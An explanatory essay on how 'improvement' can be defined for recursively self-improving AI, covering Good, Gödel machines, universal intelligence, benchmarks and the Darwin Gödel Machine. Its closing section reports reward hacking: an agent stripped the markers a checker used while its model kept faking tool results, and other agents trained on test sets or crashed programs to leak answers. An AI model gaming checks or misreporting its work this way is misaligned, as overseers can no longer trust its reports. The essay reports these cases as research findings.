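# What Counts as Improvement in Recursive Self-Improvement of AI Systems

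## What recursive self-improvement means and why it needs a measure

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps produce a better system, and that improvement helps produce the next one. The statistician I. J. Good described such a process around 1960. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the present name in the 2000s and may have coined it. The idea was speculative for decades. By 2026, AI systems were writing much of the code at some of the companies that build them, and researchers, executives and journalists were arguing about whether recursive self-improvement had begun.

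Much of that argument depends on what "better" means. A measure of improvement is the rule people use to judge whether a later system is better than an earlier one. People who use different rules can agree on every fact about a laboratory's progress and still disagree about whether its systems are improving themselves.

### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design "even better machines". Good does not state the next step, that those machines would design better ones in turn. He concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", that human intelligence would fall far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent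 machine is the last invention people will ever need to make.

The definition requires a machine to be better than people at every activity, so nobody has to weigh one activity against another. When Good writes of "even better machines", he is comparing machines with each other, and he no longer mentions the activities. If a successor proves theorems faster than its parent but writes worse prose, the definition doesn't settle which machine is better.

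Whether an intelligence explosion follows depends on the size of each gain, not only on whether each version ranks above the last. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives the example of a program that optimises other programs for speed and then works on its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more passes the gain reaches zero. Every version is at least as good as the one before, yet no explosion follows. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers addressed this with what he called a proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems (quoted in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, 2026). "Proportionate" is meaningful here only if both intelligence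 and design capacity can be expressed as numbers.

A few years earlier, Good had been more concrete. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) imagines machines progressing from the latent intelligence of a small lizard to that of a baby, and then, for a small percentage more in cost, to that of the baby Newton. People would then explain to the machine how it was built and ask it to design a "far more economical and larger machine". If it were too selfish to replace itself, they could let it improve itself "by becoming larger". Improvement here means becoming bigger and cheaper. In a note, however, Good wondered whether a brain above a certain number of neurons would run into insuperable problems of organisation, as businesses and countries can. He thought other explanations more plausible and a ceiling on machine intelligence unlikely, but the possibility is reason enough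 to distinguish size from quality and to call a larger machine better only if it does something better.

### Behaviour, procedure and improver

People who agree on a measure can still apply it to different things. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, October 2026), a review of robot learning, works through the example of a robot arm that keeps missing the same grasp.

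The arm's controller is a learner, L, and J(L) is its score on a protected evaluation of success. Behaviour improves when J(L′) > J(L), meaning that the new controller, L′, grasps better than the old one. The controller gets its skill from a learning procedure, P, which specifies what experience to collect, how to judge the outcomes, which data to train on, and how to turn the data into an update. P(L) is the learner that P produces from L on a fixed budget. To compare P with a new procedure, P′, researchers run both from the same learner, L₀, with the same resources. The new procedure is better if J(P′(L₀)) > J(P(L₀)). An improver, I, takes a history of failures, F, and returns a revised procedure, I(F). The improver may be a person, a fixed rule, a search program or a component that itself learns.

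Adding a corrected grasp to the training data repairs behaviour. The rule for choosing which failed grasps to correct is part of the procedure, and whoever or whatever changes that rule is the improver.

A robot that practises under a fixed training procedure can get better at grasping every week without recursive self-improvement. Its better grasps may also produce better data for later training, which Luo and colleagues count separately as a later-learning benefit, but the robot still improves in the way its designers chose. The process of improvement changes only when the procedure or the improver changes, and a better procedure is only a first step toward recursion. Eureka, for example, rewrites the code for a simulated robot's rewards based on training results. This improves the procedure, but the search that finds the revisions stays as its designers made it. An engineer who gets better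 at revising robots does not make the robots recursive either.

Luo and colleagues therefore set two tests for the improver. Call it I₀ before it has learned from earlier repairs and I₁ afterwards. The first test is whether, on new failures, its procedures now teach better:

J(I₁(F)) > J(I₀(F))

For the second test, I₁ revises itself. The revised version has to beat both I₁ and a revision of I₁ made without the lessons from the earlier repairs, because otherwise those lessons may have contributed nothing. The robot studies in the review support claims of better behaviour, benefits to later learning and better procedures, but none has isolated a gain from recursion.

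*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on language-model agents, uses "improver" more broadly, for whatever proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes to any part of an agent. It too warns that an agent can keep gaining capability without getting better at producing further gains.

All of these inequalities depend on the measure J, and the notation does not specify what J should be. If researchers replace the share of successful grasps with successful grasps per minute, an improver that passed both tests may fail them.

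### When improvements conflict

For software with a single job, Yampolskiy lists several ways a new version can improve on the last. It can solve the same problems faster or with less memory, make fewer errors, or find solutions closer to the best possible one. He adds that comparing errors or closeness to the best solution requires the program to do the same job from one generation to the next.

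Even speed can be hard to compare. Computer scientists usually describe an algorithm by how its work grows with the size of the problem, but Yampolskiy points out that this leaves out constant factors, which can change which algorithm is faster in practice. For example, the work of an algorithm that takes 1,000 × n steps for n items grows more slowly than that of one that takes n × n steps, but for 100 items the first needs 100,000 steps and the second only 10,000. The first is faster only above 1,000 items, so which algorithm is faster depends on the size of the jobs users give it.

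Conflicts between the kinds of improvement are harder to remove. For example, suppose the old version of a program reads 100 X-ray images a minute and gets 2 wrong, while the new version reads 300 a minute and gets 15 wrong. The new version is three times as fast, but its error rate is 5% instead of 2%. If each correct reading earns one point and each wrong one loses k points, the old version scores 98 − 2k points a minute and the new one scores 285 − 15k. The new version is better if k is below about 14 and worse if k is above that. In a clinic with only 100 images a day, the extra speed has no value, so the old version is better whatever k is.

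The value of k depends on what the readings are for, so nobody can find it by inspecting the program. If the readings are used as training labels for the program's successor, k depends on how much a wrong label harms that successor, so the measure of one generation depends partly on the next.

This problem is much larger for general-purpose systems, because a gain in one domain may come with a loss in another. Yampolskiy concedes that this makes it hard to call an updated version an improvement. He proposes looking for a higher degree of intelligence, approximated by IQ tests adapted to machines, but then what counts as improvement depends on what those tests measure.

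### The dispute over definitions in 2026

Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sorted the definitions of recursive self-improvement in use in 2026 into three groups. Everyone they surveyed thought the term involved some feedback from what models can do to how models improve, but people disagreed about how much feedback was enough to count.

Some people, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback in which a technology contributes to its own improvement. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied the term this way in May to Anthropic's report of signs that AI was helping to speed up AI research. By this definition, the process is plainly under way. But people have long used tools to make better tools, and, as Cunningham and colleagues observe, the definition could fit almost any technology in human history.

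Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, uses a much stricter definition. METR's researchers place him among those who reserve the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. In *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that self-improvement is real but denies that it leads to a fast takeoff. He expects friction to reduce the gains, and progress to look closer to linear than exponential in retrospect.

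In their June 2026 Anthropic essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve the term recursive self-improvement for a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and add, "We are not there yet." Clark soon also allowed a looser reading. In *Import AI 460* (2026), an issue of his newsletter, he distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which a system designs its successor alone, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories shows a compounding speed-up. Cunningham's survey records both versions.

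Autonomy and acceleration can occur separately. An AI system might run a laboratory by itself but make smaller gains each year because good ideas had become harder to find. A laboratory might also speed up year after year while people still chose the experiments, and Favaro and Clark think something like this is the most likely near future. Their other two scenarios are a stall, which they consider unlikely, and full recursive self-improvement. Their definition also doesn't require a successor to be better, so taken literally, it would include a system that designed an inferior successor without human help.

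The essay reports several different sizes for roughly the same change. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without any AI, and Favaro and Clark expect that the true figure was somewhat lower. They also report a test in which a Claude model has to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

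In that last test, the faster code must still pass the same correctness checks, so a model cannot gain speed by allowing errors, as the X-ray program did. But the measured speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and the authors warn against reading it as a speed-up of real training.

The choice of cases matters as much as the choice of unit. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course and asked models to propose the next step. As judged by another Claude model, Mythos Preview's proposal beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. These results are good evidence that Claude has become better at parts of AI research, but they do not meet the tests of Luo and colleagues, because none of them compares a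 successor built with Claude's help with a matched successor built without it.

### What a definition has to state

A coherent definition has to specify what people are comparing, whether two controllers, two training procedures, two improvers, or two laboratories including their staff. Yampolskiy classes teams of people and AI systems separately, as indirect recursive improvement, because the scientists in them remain unenhanced. The definition must also specify the measure and include a rule for cases such as the X-ray program, where one quality rises and another falls. It must identify who applies the measure: the developers, an outside examiner, another AI model, or, as the computer scientist Matt Mahoney has demanded, the improving system itself.

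The remaining item is which resources stay fixed. Almost any system performs better with more memory or a faster processor, but Yampolskiy does not count this as recursive because the system has not become better at improving itself. To qualify, it would have to engineer a faster kind of memory rather than buy more of the old kind. By that rule, Good's machine that improves itself "by becoming larger" qualifies only if its new size makes it a better designer. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the disputed term and ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or chips.

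Writers on the subject have defined "better" in four main ways. Two concern performance, measured by greater success at a goal or higher scores on tests. The third is having more computing power or using it better. The fourth is evolutionary fitness, a system's expected success at surviving and leaving copies in competition with others.

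## The view that improvement is greater success at a goal

On this view, a change improves a system if it makes the system more likely to achieve a fixed goal, or raises its expected degree of success. The view is attractive because a goal determines how to weigh gains in some qualities against losses in others. Nobody could rank the two X-ray programs without a value for k, the penalty for a wrong reading. A stated goal, such as scoring the most points per day in a particular clinic, fixes both k and the number of images, which is enough to rank them.

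### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber, in *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners* (2005), describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only once it has proved that the rewrite pays. He calls it a Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel, who studied formulas that refer to themselves. It is a mathematical design, and it starts from a utility function, which turns the goal into a number:

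u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the machine's whole internal state, including its program, and Env is the state of its surroundings. The reward at time step t is r(t), and T is the last step of the machine's lifetime. E[… | s, Env] is the expected value of the sum, given those two states. Designers can use another function, such as worst-case reward.

The machine also starts with axioms, which are statements it may use without proof. Some describe how the hardware moves from one state to the next. Others set costs and rewards, such as a penalty when a robot bumps into an obstacle, or state what the designers know about the environment. There are also axioms for arithmetic, probability and string handling, for the initial contents of memory, and for the utility function. The initial contents include the machine's own program. This isn't circular, because a program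 can contain a complete description of itself, just as some programs print their own source code.

The initial program does two jobs. It acts on the environment with some ordinary learning method, which may be a poor one, and it searches for proofs. The searcher runs short programs that write proofs. These can lengthen a proof only through fixed instructions, which add an axiom, apply a rule of inference or record an observed part of the machine's state, so no invalid step can enter. Alongside each proof the searcher keeps a candidate rewrite, called switchprog. It looks for a proof that ends in this theorem:

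utility of running switchprog now > utility of continuing with the present program

When it finds one, the machine runs switchprog, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine makes a rewrite only after proving that it would earn more reward than continuing to search for other rewrites. Suppose the present program would earn 100 units of reward over its remaining life if it never changed, and a rewrite would raise that to 110 but delete the proof searcher. If further searching would lead to a different rewrite that earns a net 130 units, the theorem needed to justify the first rewrite is false, so the machine does not give up the larger gain for the smaller one. Schmidhuber proves that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal in this sense, relative to its axioms, resources and initial search method.

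Proof matters more when changes build on one another. If each rewrite had an independent 1% chance of doing serious harm, a series of 100 rewrites would have only about a 37% chance of avoiding serious harm. However, a valid proof can still conclude that a harmful rewrite is useful if it relies on a false axiom, such as one about the environment.

### Why useful proofs are hard to find

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system of the kind the machine uses leaves some true statements unprovable if it includes arithmetic, so the machine must ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove, even with unlimited computing power. Schmidhuber adds that one can construct environments and utility functions for which the machine never proves the required theorem.

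Other proofs exist but are too long to find. Trying every candidate proof in order of length takes time exponential in the length. There are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits, each about as long as a dozen characters of text, and a computer that checked a trillion a second would need about 40 billion years to check them all. Schmidhuber's searcher is much faster when a short program can generate a long proof, but nothing guarantees that a useful rewrite has such a proof. A proof that a new learning rule will raise a robot's expected lifetime reward, for example, must also account for everything the robot may encounter.

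Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system of this strength cannot prove that everything it proves is true. Yampolskiy counts this as a further obstacle, because a machine needs that assurance to verify that modified versions of itself still serve the original goal. If a successor will act on whatever it proves, the parent has to show that those proofs are sound, and it cannot show this in general for a successor that uses the parent's own axioms. Yampolskiy also cites the procrastination paradox, in which a change is as good later as now, so a machine can put it off forever. The Gödel machine is open to this in principle, because it switches only if switching now is strictly better than continuing, and continuing includes the option of switching one step later. But under a utility function that adds up rewards over a finite life, a delay usually loses some reward, so the paradox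 arises only where waiting loses none.

Schmidhuber's response to the limits of proof is that without a proof of a rewrite's utility, "humans cannot do much either". This isn't convincing, because engineers improve software every day by testing it, without proof of how it will perform in the future. Nivel and Thórisson, whose work Yampolskiy surveys, insist that self-programming has to proceed by experiment because no other approach is tractable. Recent coding agents that edit their own code also rely on experiment. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) presents its agent as an approximation of the optimal self-improving machine, and the earlier agents it discusses favour versions that score higher on software benchmarks.

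### Doing the job and finding a successor

The Gödel machine combines present performance and the benefits of later rewrites in one sum. Wang (2018), in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, separates them. His system has a finite set of programs, each of which writes other programs with fixed probabilities. The current program proposes a successor, which replaces it only if the successor's score is better. A program's score is the expected number of steps from it to the best program, so lower is better. This score need not match how useful the program is in the meantime.

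Wang gives an example with four programs, of which p₁ is the best. Program p₂ writes p₁ three times in four, so it needs 4/3 steps on average to reach p₁. Program p₃ writes each of the four equally often and needs 8/3 steps. Program p₄ writes p₂ 58% of the time and itself otherwise, and needs about 3.06 steps. By this measure, a change from p₄ to p₃ is an improvement, even if p₄ does the actual job better.

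In simulations with up to about a million programs, the process started from a program that chose successors at random, and the expected number of steps grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of programs. This is very efficient if only the steps are counted, but Wang had computed all the scores beforehand, which he notes takes longer than trying every program to find the best. The definition is coherent, but using it as it stands requires already having found the program that the process is supposed to discover.

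### Mahoney's improving sequence

In September 2008 Matt Mahoney announced a draft paper on SL4, a mailing list where people discussed self-improving AI. The paper offered a formal definition of recursive self-improvement, along with a "rather trivial" program that he said improved itself recursively. Yampolskiy sets out the definition in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*. A goal, G, is a function that assigns a real number to every natural number. G can score any output, because outputs can be encoded as natural numbers. P(t) is the output of program P when it receives t as input and runs for t steps, or 0 if it has not finished by then. P has the goal G if extra running time never lowers its score and enough extra time always raises it.

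Program Q improves on P if both have the goal G and Q has the better scores when the two are compared across running times. An improving sequence is an infinite series of programs P₁, P₂, P₃, … in which each improves on the one before. Mahoney uses the input −1 to request a program's successor. P₁ is recursively self-improving if P₁(−1) = P₂, P₂(−1) = P₃ and so on forever, and the series is an improving sequence.

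Yampolskiy reports that Mahoney also proved that the algorithmic complexity of Pₙ, the length of the shortest program that produces it, grows no faster than the logarithm of n. Anyone who has P₁ can produce Pₙ by generating a successor n − 1 times, so a full description of Pₙ needs only P₁, a short instruction to repeat, and the number n. Writing down a million takes about 20 bits, so after a million generations the program has gained at most about 20 bits of complexity, plus a fixed amount that doesn't depend on n.

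Yampolskiy concludes that such a process could gain very little knowledge in practice. That follows only if greater ability requires greater complexity, and the essay *Complexity and Intelligence* gives good reasons to think it does not. Random noise has the highest complexity and no ability. A program of a few hundred bits might, with enough memory and time, simulate a universe containing civilisations. The mathematicians in those civilisations would be no more complex, in this technical sense, than the program.

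The same dispute had come up on SL4 a few months before Mahoney's draft. Peter de Blanc described a machine that copies itself and adds one to a serial number each time. There are only finitely many machines of any given complexity, so eventually a machine in the series must produce one more complex than itself. McCabe (2008), replying in the thread *Is there a model for RSI?*, agreed but thought this was irrelevant, because a billion PCs have nearly the same complexity as one PC and far more computing capacity.

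Mahoney's bound limits how much information about the world a program can gain without input. Such a program cannot, for example, produce a successor that contains information about how a coin landed outside it. But a chess program can play far better after a million games against itself, even though it has gained almost no complexity apart from any random choices it drew from outside.

### Is self-rewriting only a longer run?

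The day after Mahoney's announcement, Denis (2008), a contributor to the SL4 thread *A model of RSI*, objected that "rewriting itself" is an illusion. A computer stores both a program and its data as contents of memory. His example was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between pegs. A program that solves it keeps a changing list of moves still to make. Someone who watched only the list could mistake it for a program rewriting itself, when the real program had not changed. In the same way, one can regard P₁, P₂, P₃ and the rest as stages in the run of a single fixed program.

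Mahoney conceded that his definitions did not distinguish a program that rewrites itself from a simple program with a goal, whose output would get better if it had more time. He then looked for another distinction. Books on how to write books and computer-aided design of faster computers seemed to him like self-improvement, while machine learning, human education and biological evolution did not. He wanted to capture the idea that the process uses no outside information and that the agents who carry it out know the goal and can test their progress toward it. He asked the list how to express this as a property of Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

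Yampolskiy's argument goes further than Denis's. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem, but rewrites itself into one that can. The rewriting was then part of how the original program solved the problem, so the original could solve it all along, which contradicts the assumption. He suggests that no program can therefore intentionally make itself more capable. *Complexity and Intelligence* dismisses this kind of reasoning by remarking that it would make Einstein's mother a great physicist.

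A better reply to both arguments is to hold running time fixed. Suppose a program scores 50 on a new problem after an hour and 80 after a hundred hours. If it spends ninety-nine hours rewriting itself and then scores 80 on a fresh problem within an hour, it has changed in a way that a user would notice and pay for. It doesn't matter whether programmers would call the changed part code or data. Denis was right that "self-rewriting" does not mark a real difference, and Mahoney's definition needs the equal budget that Luo and colleagues put into theirs.

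### Universal intelligence

A single goal is a poor standard for a general-purpose system. Yampolskiy asks how to compare a program that is better at chess with one that is better at poker. Mahoney (2025), in *The Future of AI*, says that intelligence "is not a point on a line" and that computers have long been smarter than people on some tests. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, nevertheless proposed a line that could hold any agent whatever. They rejected IQ for the purpose because an IQ score gives a person's standing within a group, and the population of machines keeps changing. Their measure is absolute:

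Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The agent, π, is a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, returns an observation and a reward after each action. E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and V(π, μ) is π's expected total reward in μ. K(μ), the environment's complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program for it on a chosen universal computer, called the reference machine. Υ(π), the agent's universal intelligence, is its average success over all environments in E. Simpler environments count more, because each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

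The examiner uses rewards instead of instructions because a machine, like an animal, may not understand language. Legg and Hutter admit that a low score may mean the agent never worked out what the task was. Their measure gives extra weight to simple environments, and human tests can favor simplicity too. In Raven's matrices, where people continue a series of shapes, the right answer is the one that follows from the simplest pattern.

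The formula's ranking of two agents can depend on the choice of reference machine. In an example with two environments, the first has a complexity of 3 bits and so a weight of 1/8, and the second has a complexity of 5 bits and so a weight of 1/32. Agent A scores 0.4 in the first and 0.8 in the second, while Agent B scores 0.7 and 0.2, so B ranks higher. A different reference machine might need 5 bits for the first environment and 3 for the second, which would swap the weights and rank A higher.

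| Weights of the two environments | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/8 and 1/32 | 0.4/8 + 0.8/32 = 0.075 | 0.7/8 + 0.2/32 ≈ 0.094 |
| 1/32 and 1/8 | 0.4/32 + 0.8/8 ≈ 0.113 | 0.7/32 + 0.2/8 ≈ 0.047 |

B scores higher with the original weights, but after the swap A scores more than twice as high as B. If B is A's successor, the change from A to B is therefore an improvement under one reference machine and a decline under the other.

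### How much the reference machine matters

The choice of reference machine can reverse a ranking of agents, despite the common defence that it makes only a limited difference. The defence is that a program written for one universal computer will run on another with the help of a translator, so the two complexities differ by at most the translator's length. But a few bits can be enough to change the ranking. Given any reference machine and any environment, one can build a new machine that produces this environment on reading the single bit 0 and, on reading a 1, treats the rest of the input as the old machine would. The complexity of every other environment rises by at most one bit, yet the favoured one now has a weight of 1/2 and all the others together have less than that. An agent that scores 1 in the favoured environment will therefore outrank any agent that scores 0 there, however the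 two perform elsewhere.

Defenders can require the reference machine itself to be simple, which excludes machines rigged for one environment. But several simple machines remain, and "simple" again needs a standard. For judging a line of successors, it helps more to fix the machine in advance, so that every generation faces the same weights and nobody can later pick a machine that favors the latest version. A successor that does at least as well as its parent in every environment and better in one ranks higher on every reference machine, but real successors seldom meet that condition.

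A more familiar complaint is that the measure cannot be computed. No program can calculate K(μ) for every environment, and the sum has infinitely many terms. One reply is that a definition can be exact even if people can only estimate the quantity it defines, for instance by sampling environments, much as they treat a benchmark as a sample of all tasks. This reply has some force, but Legg and Hutter say that a definition of intelligence should ideally be "practically realisable as an effective intelligence test", and an estimate from a sample depends heavily on who chose the sample.

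The formula also does not account for computation time. Agent and environment take turns, and the agent may compute for any length of time before it acts. A successor that chooses the same actions a thousand times faster therefore gets the same score. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, has the highest possible score, but no computer can run it. This makes universal intelligence a strange measure for recursive self-improvement, where speed may be most of what a successor gains. The Gödel machine's utility function is better in this respect because it penalizes every computation.

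### The no-free-lunch theorems

According to the no-free-lunch theorems, which come from work on search and learning, every method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. Suppose a program predicts the next bit in a string, and all strings are equally likely. For every string that continues with a 1, there is another, identical up to that point, that continues with a 0. Every prediction rule is therefore right half the time on average, and no revision can improve on its predecessor. Yampolskiy uses the theorems to argue against a blind search through all possible designs for minds, since the searcher has no information to narrow the search.

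The theorems do not apply to universal intelligence, because Legg and Hutter do not weight all problems equally. If each bit has a 75% chance of repeating the previous one, a program that predicts repetition is right 75% of the time and one that predicts change is right 25% of the time, so switching from predicting change to predicting repetition is a clear improvement. The theorems also give no reason to expect self-improvement to fail in practice, since people do not meet all possible problems equally often either.

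The ranking of systems comes entirely from the weights given to different problems. Anyone who says that one system is better than another in general is assuming that some problems are more common or more important than others. The ranking depends on the reference machine because choosing the machine is a way of choosing the weights.

### When the goal itself changes

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed goal, but Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, lists the goal system as one level on which an AI can improve itself, alongside hardware, learning and code. If the goal is the standard of improvement, it is hard to see what makes one goal better than another. A system might aim to prove as many theorems as possible and prove 100 a day, 20 of them with proofs short enough for people to read. Its successor might aim only for readable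 proofs and prove 60 theorems a day, 50 of them readably. The successor is worse by the parent's goal (60 theorems against 100) but better by its own (50 readable proofs against 20). The two systems share no standard for deciding which is better, and measuring either one further would not provide one.

Improvement can be judged by the system's original goal, as in the Gödel machine. The theorem the machine must prove before changing itself refers to its present utility function, so it will adopt a new goal only if doing so brings more of what the old one rewards. This rule can approve changes that harm the agent. Yampolskiy describes the "Simpleton Gambit" of the AI researchers Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, in which an agent accepts a damaging modification because someone offers a high enough reward. The modification counts as an improvement by the agent's original goal, even if it leaves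 the agent able to do very little.

Keeping the original goal is also a technical problem. Yampolskiy points out that a proof of correctness covers only the code it is about, so each rewrite needs a new proof. He suspects that re-proving slightly modified code may be easier than proving something wholly new. That would favour small changes, but he also says that recursive self-improvement is distinguished by its potential to replace the whole algorithm several times.

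Universal intelligence avoids the problem in a different way. The rewards come from the environments, so an agent's own aims affect its score only through its actions. If a successor stops pursuing those rewards and follows its own aim instead, its score falls, even if it has become much better at achieving that aim. The formula can always compare the two agents, but it does so using goals chosen by the examiner, which neither agent has to share.

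## The view that improvement is higher scores on tests

Nobody can run an agent through every computable environment, so people who build AI systems usually compare them on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. On this view, a later system is better than an earlier one if it gets a higher score. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces the practice to the Common Task Framework of the 1980s, in which competing groups worked on the same task and were ranked by a shared metric. The framework was a response to an influential complaint that an appealing theory had distracted researchers from how well their systems performed.

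That history contains much of the case for benchmarks. The tasks and the scoring rule are public, so a rival who doubts a result can rerun the test. The rule is also set before the result is known, so a developer whose new system writes well but calculates badly cannot decide afterwards that writing was what mattered. The rule settles trade-offs like the one between the two X-ray programs, at least within the test. If every task counts equally, a successor that gains five tasks and loses three has improved. Benchmarks are also cheap to run. As *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) observes, companies can use them throughout a model's development to get frequent signals of its performance.

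Ease of testing matters most inside a self-improvement loop. Unlike a Gödel machine, a program that relies on test results doesn't have to prove that an edit will help before making it. It can edit itself, attempt 60 programming tasks, count the passes and go on to the next edit without waiting for a person to judge the outcome.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues built a system of this kind in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). Its agents are programs that use a language model to write and edit code. They rewrite the scaffold, which is the code around the model, including its instructions, tools and way of working, but the model does not change. The first agent had only two tools, one to run commands and one to show a file or overwrite all of it.

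The machine used two benchmarks. SWE-bench gives an agent a code repository and a report of a real bug, and hidden tests check whether the agent's changes fix it. Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked for unsolvable tasks. Polyglot consists of smaller programming exercises in several languages.

The machine keeps an archive of agents, which at the start contains only the first one. To choose a parent from the archive, it gives each agent a weight:

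w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here s is the agent's score as a fraction, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights, and agents with perfect scores can't be selected. An agent's weight rises with its score and falls as it has more children. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. One that solves 30% and has no children gets about 0.12, so the machine is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent.

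Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. On SWE-bench, it is also given the hidden tests for that task. It proposes one improvement, which must not be specific to the failed task. The parent receives this proposal as a programming task and edits its own code to implement it, which produces a child agent.

The child then takes the benchmark in stages. It first attempts 10 tasks to check that it can still edit code, and if it can, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, if the child solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive, it attempts another 140. The archive keeps every child that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent, because a poor agent may lead to a good one later. In the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, the score fell twice from parent to child.

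After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the tasks used during the run, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The useful edits included a tool that replaces a single passage instead of a whole file, and a procedure for making several attempts at a task and having a model pick the best.

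Zhang and colleagues also ran restricted versions of the machine:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the highest scorer as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, the machine made almost no progress. The full machine gained 30 points on SWE-bench, compared with 19 when the first agent made every edit, so letting improved agents make the edits added 11. Three runs of the full machine on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its result there did not come from one lucky run.

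These 11 points do not establish that later agents are better at improving agents. Zhang and colleagues assume that they are, because editing one's own code is a programming job. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, a review of how researchers evaluate self-improving systems, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) explain that such runs cannot settle the question because the editor and the program it edits change together. Suppose any editor would add 10 points to one program and 80 to another. If an early editor works on the first program and a later editor works on the second, the later one looks far better even though the two are equally good. Researchers can separate the editor's effect from the program's with a swap test, which gives both editors the same program and the same budget. This is much like the first test that Luo and colleagues set for an improver.

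### Gains from selection alone

The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the tasks that guided its selection but only 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the first agent scored about 14% on both. Some drop is expected whenever an agent is selected for having the highest of many noisy scores.

Chen and colleagues calculate how large the effect can be. Suppose a loop tries 99 edits that make no difference, and adopts an edit whenever its measured score beats the current best. If the errors in the scores are independent and follow a bell curve, the loop adopts about four useless edits on average, and its reported gain averages 2.5 standard deviations of the error. For an agent that has a 50% chance of solving each of 60 tasks, the standard deviation is about 6.5 points, so the loop would report a gain of about 16 points on average when nothing had improved.

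Real errors are not independent, since every agent faces the same tasks, and Chen and colleagues offer the calculation only as a reference point. For 80 useless edits to an agent with a true success rate of 20%, the same calculation gives an apparent gain of between 12 and 13 points on 60 tasks. The Darwin machine's 30-point gain on SWE-bench is much larger.

A better check is to use tasks that had no part in the selection. The agent the machine developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the first agent's 14.2%. The agent developed on Polyglot made a smaller gain on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%. Changing the language model gave equally uneven results. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the scaffold developed on SWE-bench raised the SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5%. The scaffold developed on Polyglot with o3-mini raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Polyglot score only from 32.0% to 33.3%, a difference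 of about three tasks in 225. Some of the edits were clearly useful beyond the tasks used to select them, but one cannot tell from the original score how much they will help elsewhere.

### Raising the score without doing the task

Zhang and colleagues also used the machine on a different problem, which is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes writes out a command and its supposed result as ordinary text without running anything. In one log it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. To detect this, the researchers had the scaffold add markers to the log whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool. Agents could score up to 2 points, averaged over three tasks.

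One agent scored 1.67 by legitimate means. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits, but the model still invented tool results. Against its instructions, the agent had removed the markers that the checker looked for in the log. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that this kind of hacking was more frequent when the code was visible.

Other loops have had similar failures. The essay *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes agents that trained on the test set, and one that wrote a program to crash on purpose so that the error messages would reveal the answers. A loop can also fail when no agent cheats. Chen and colleagues cite a robotics study in which one change after another passed its tests while the robot never succeeded at the target task.

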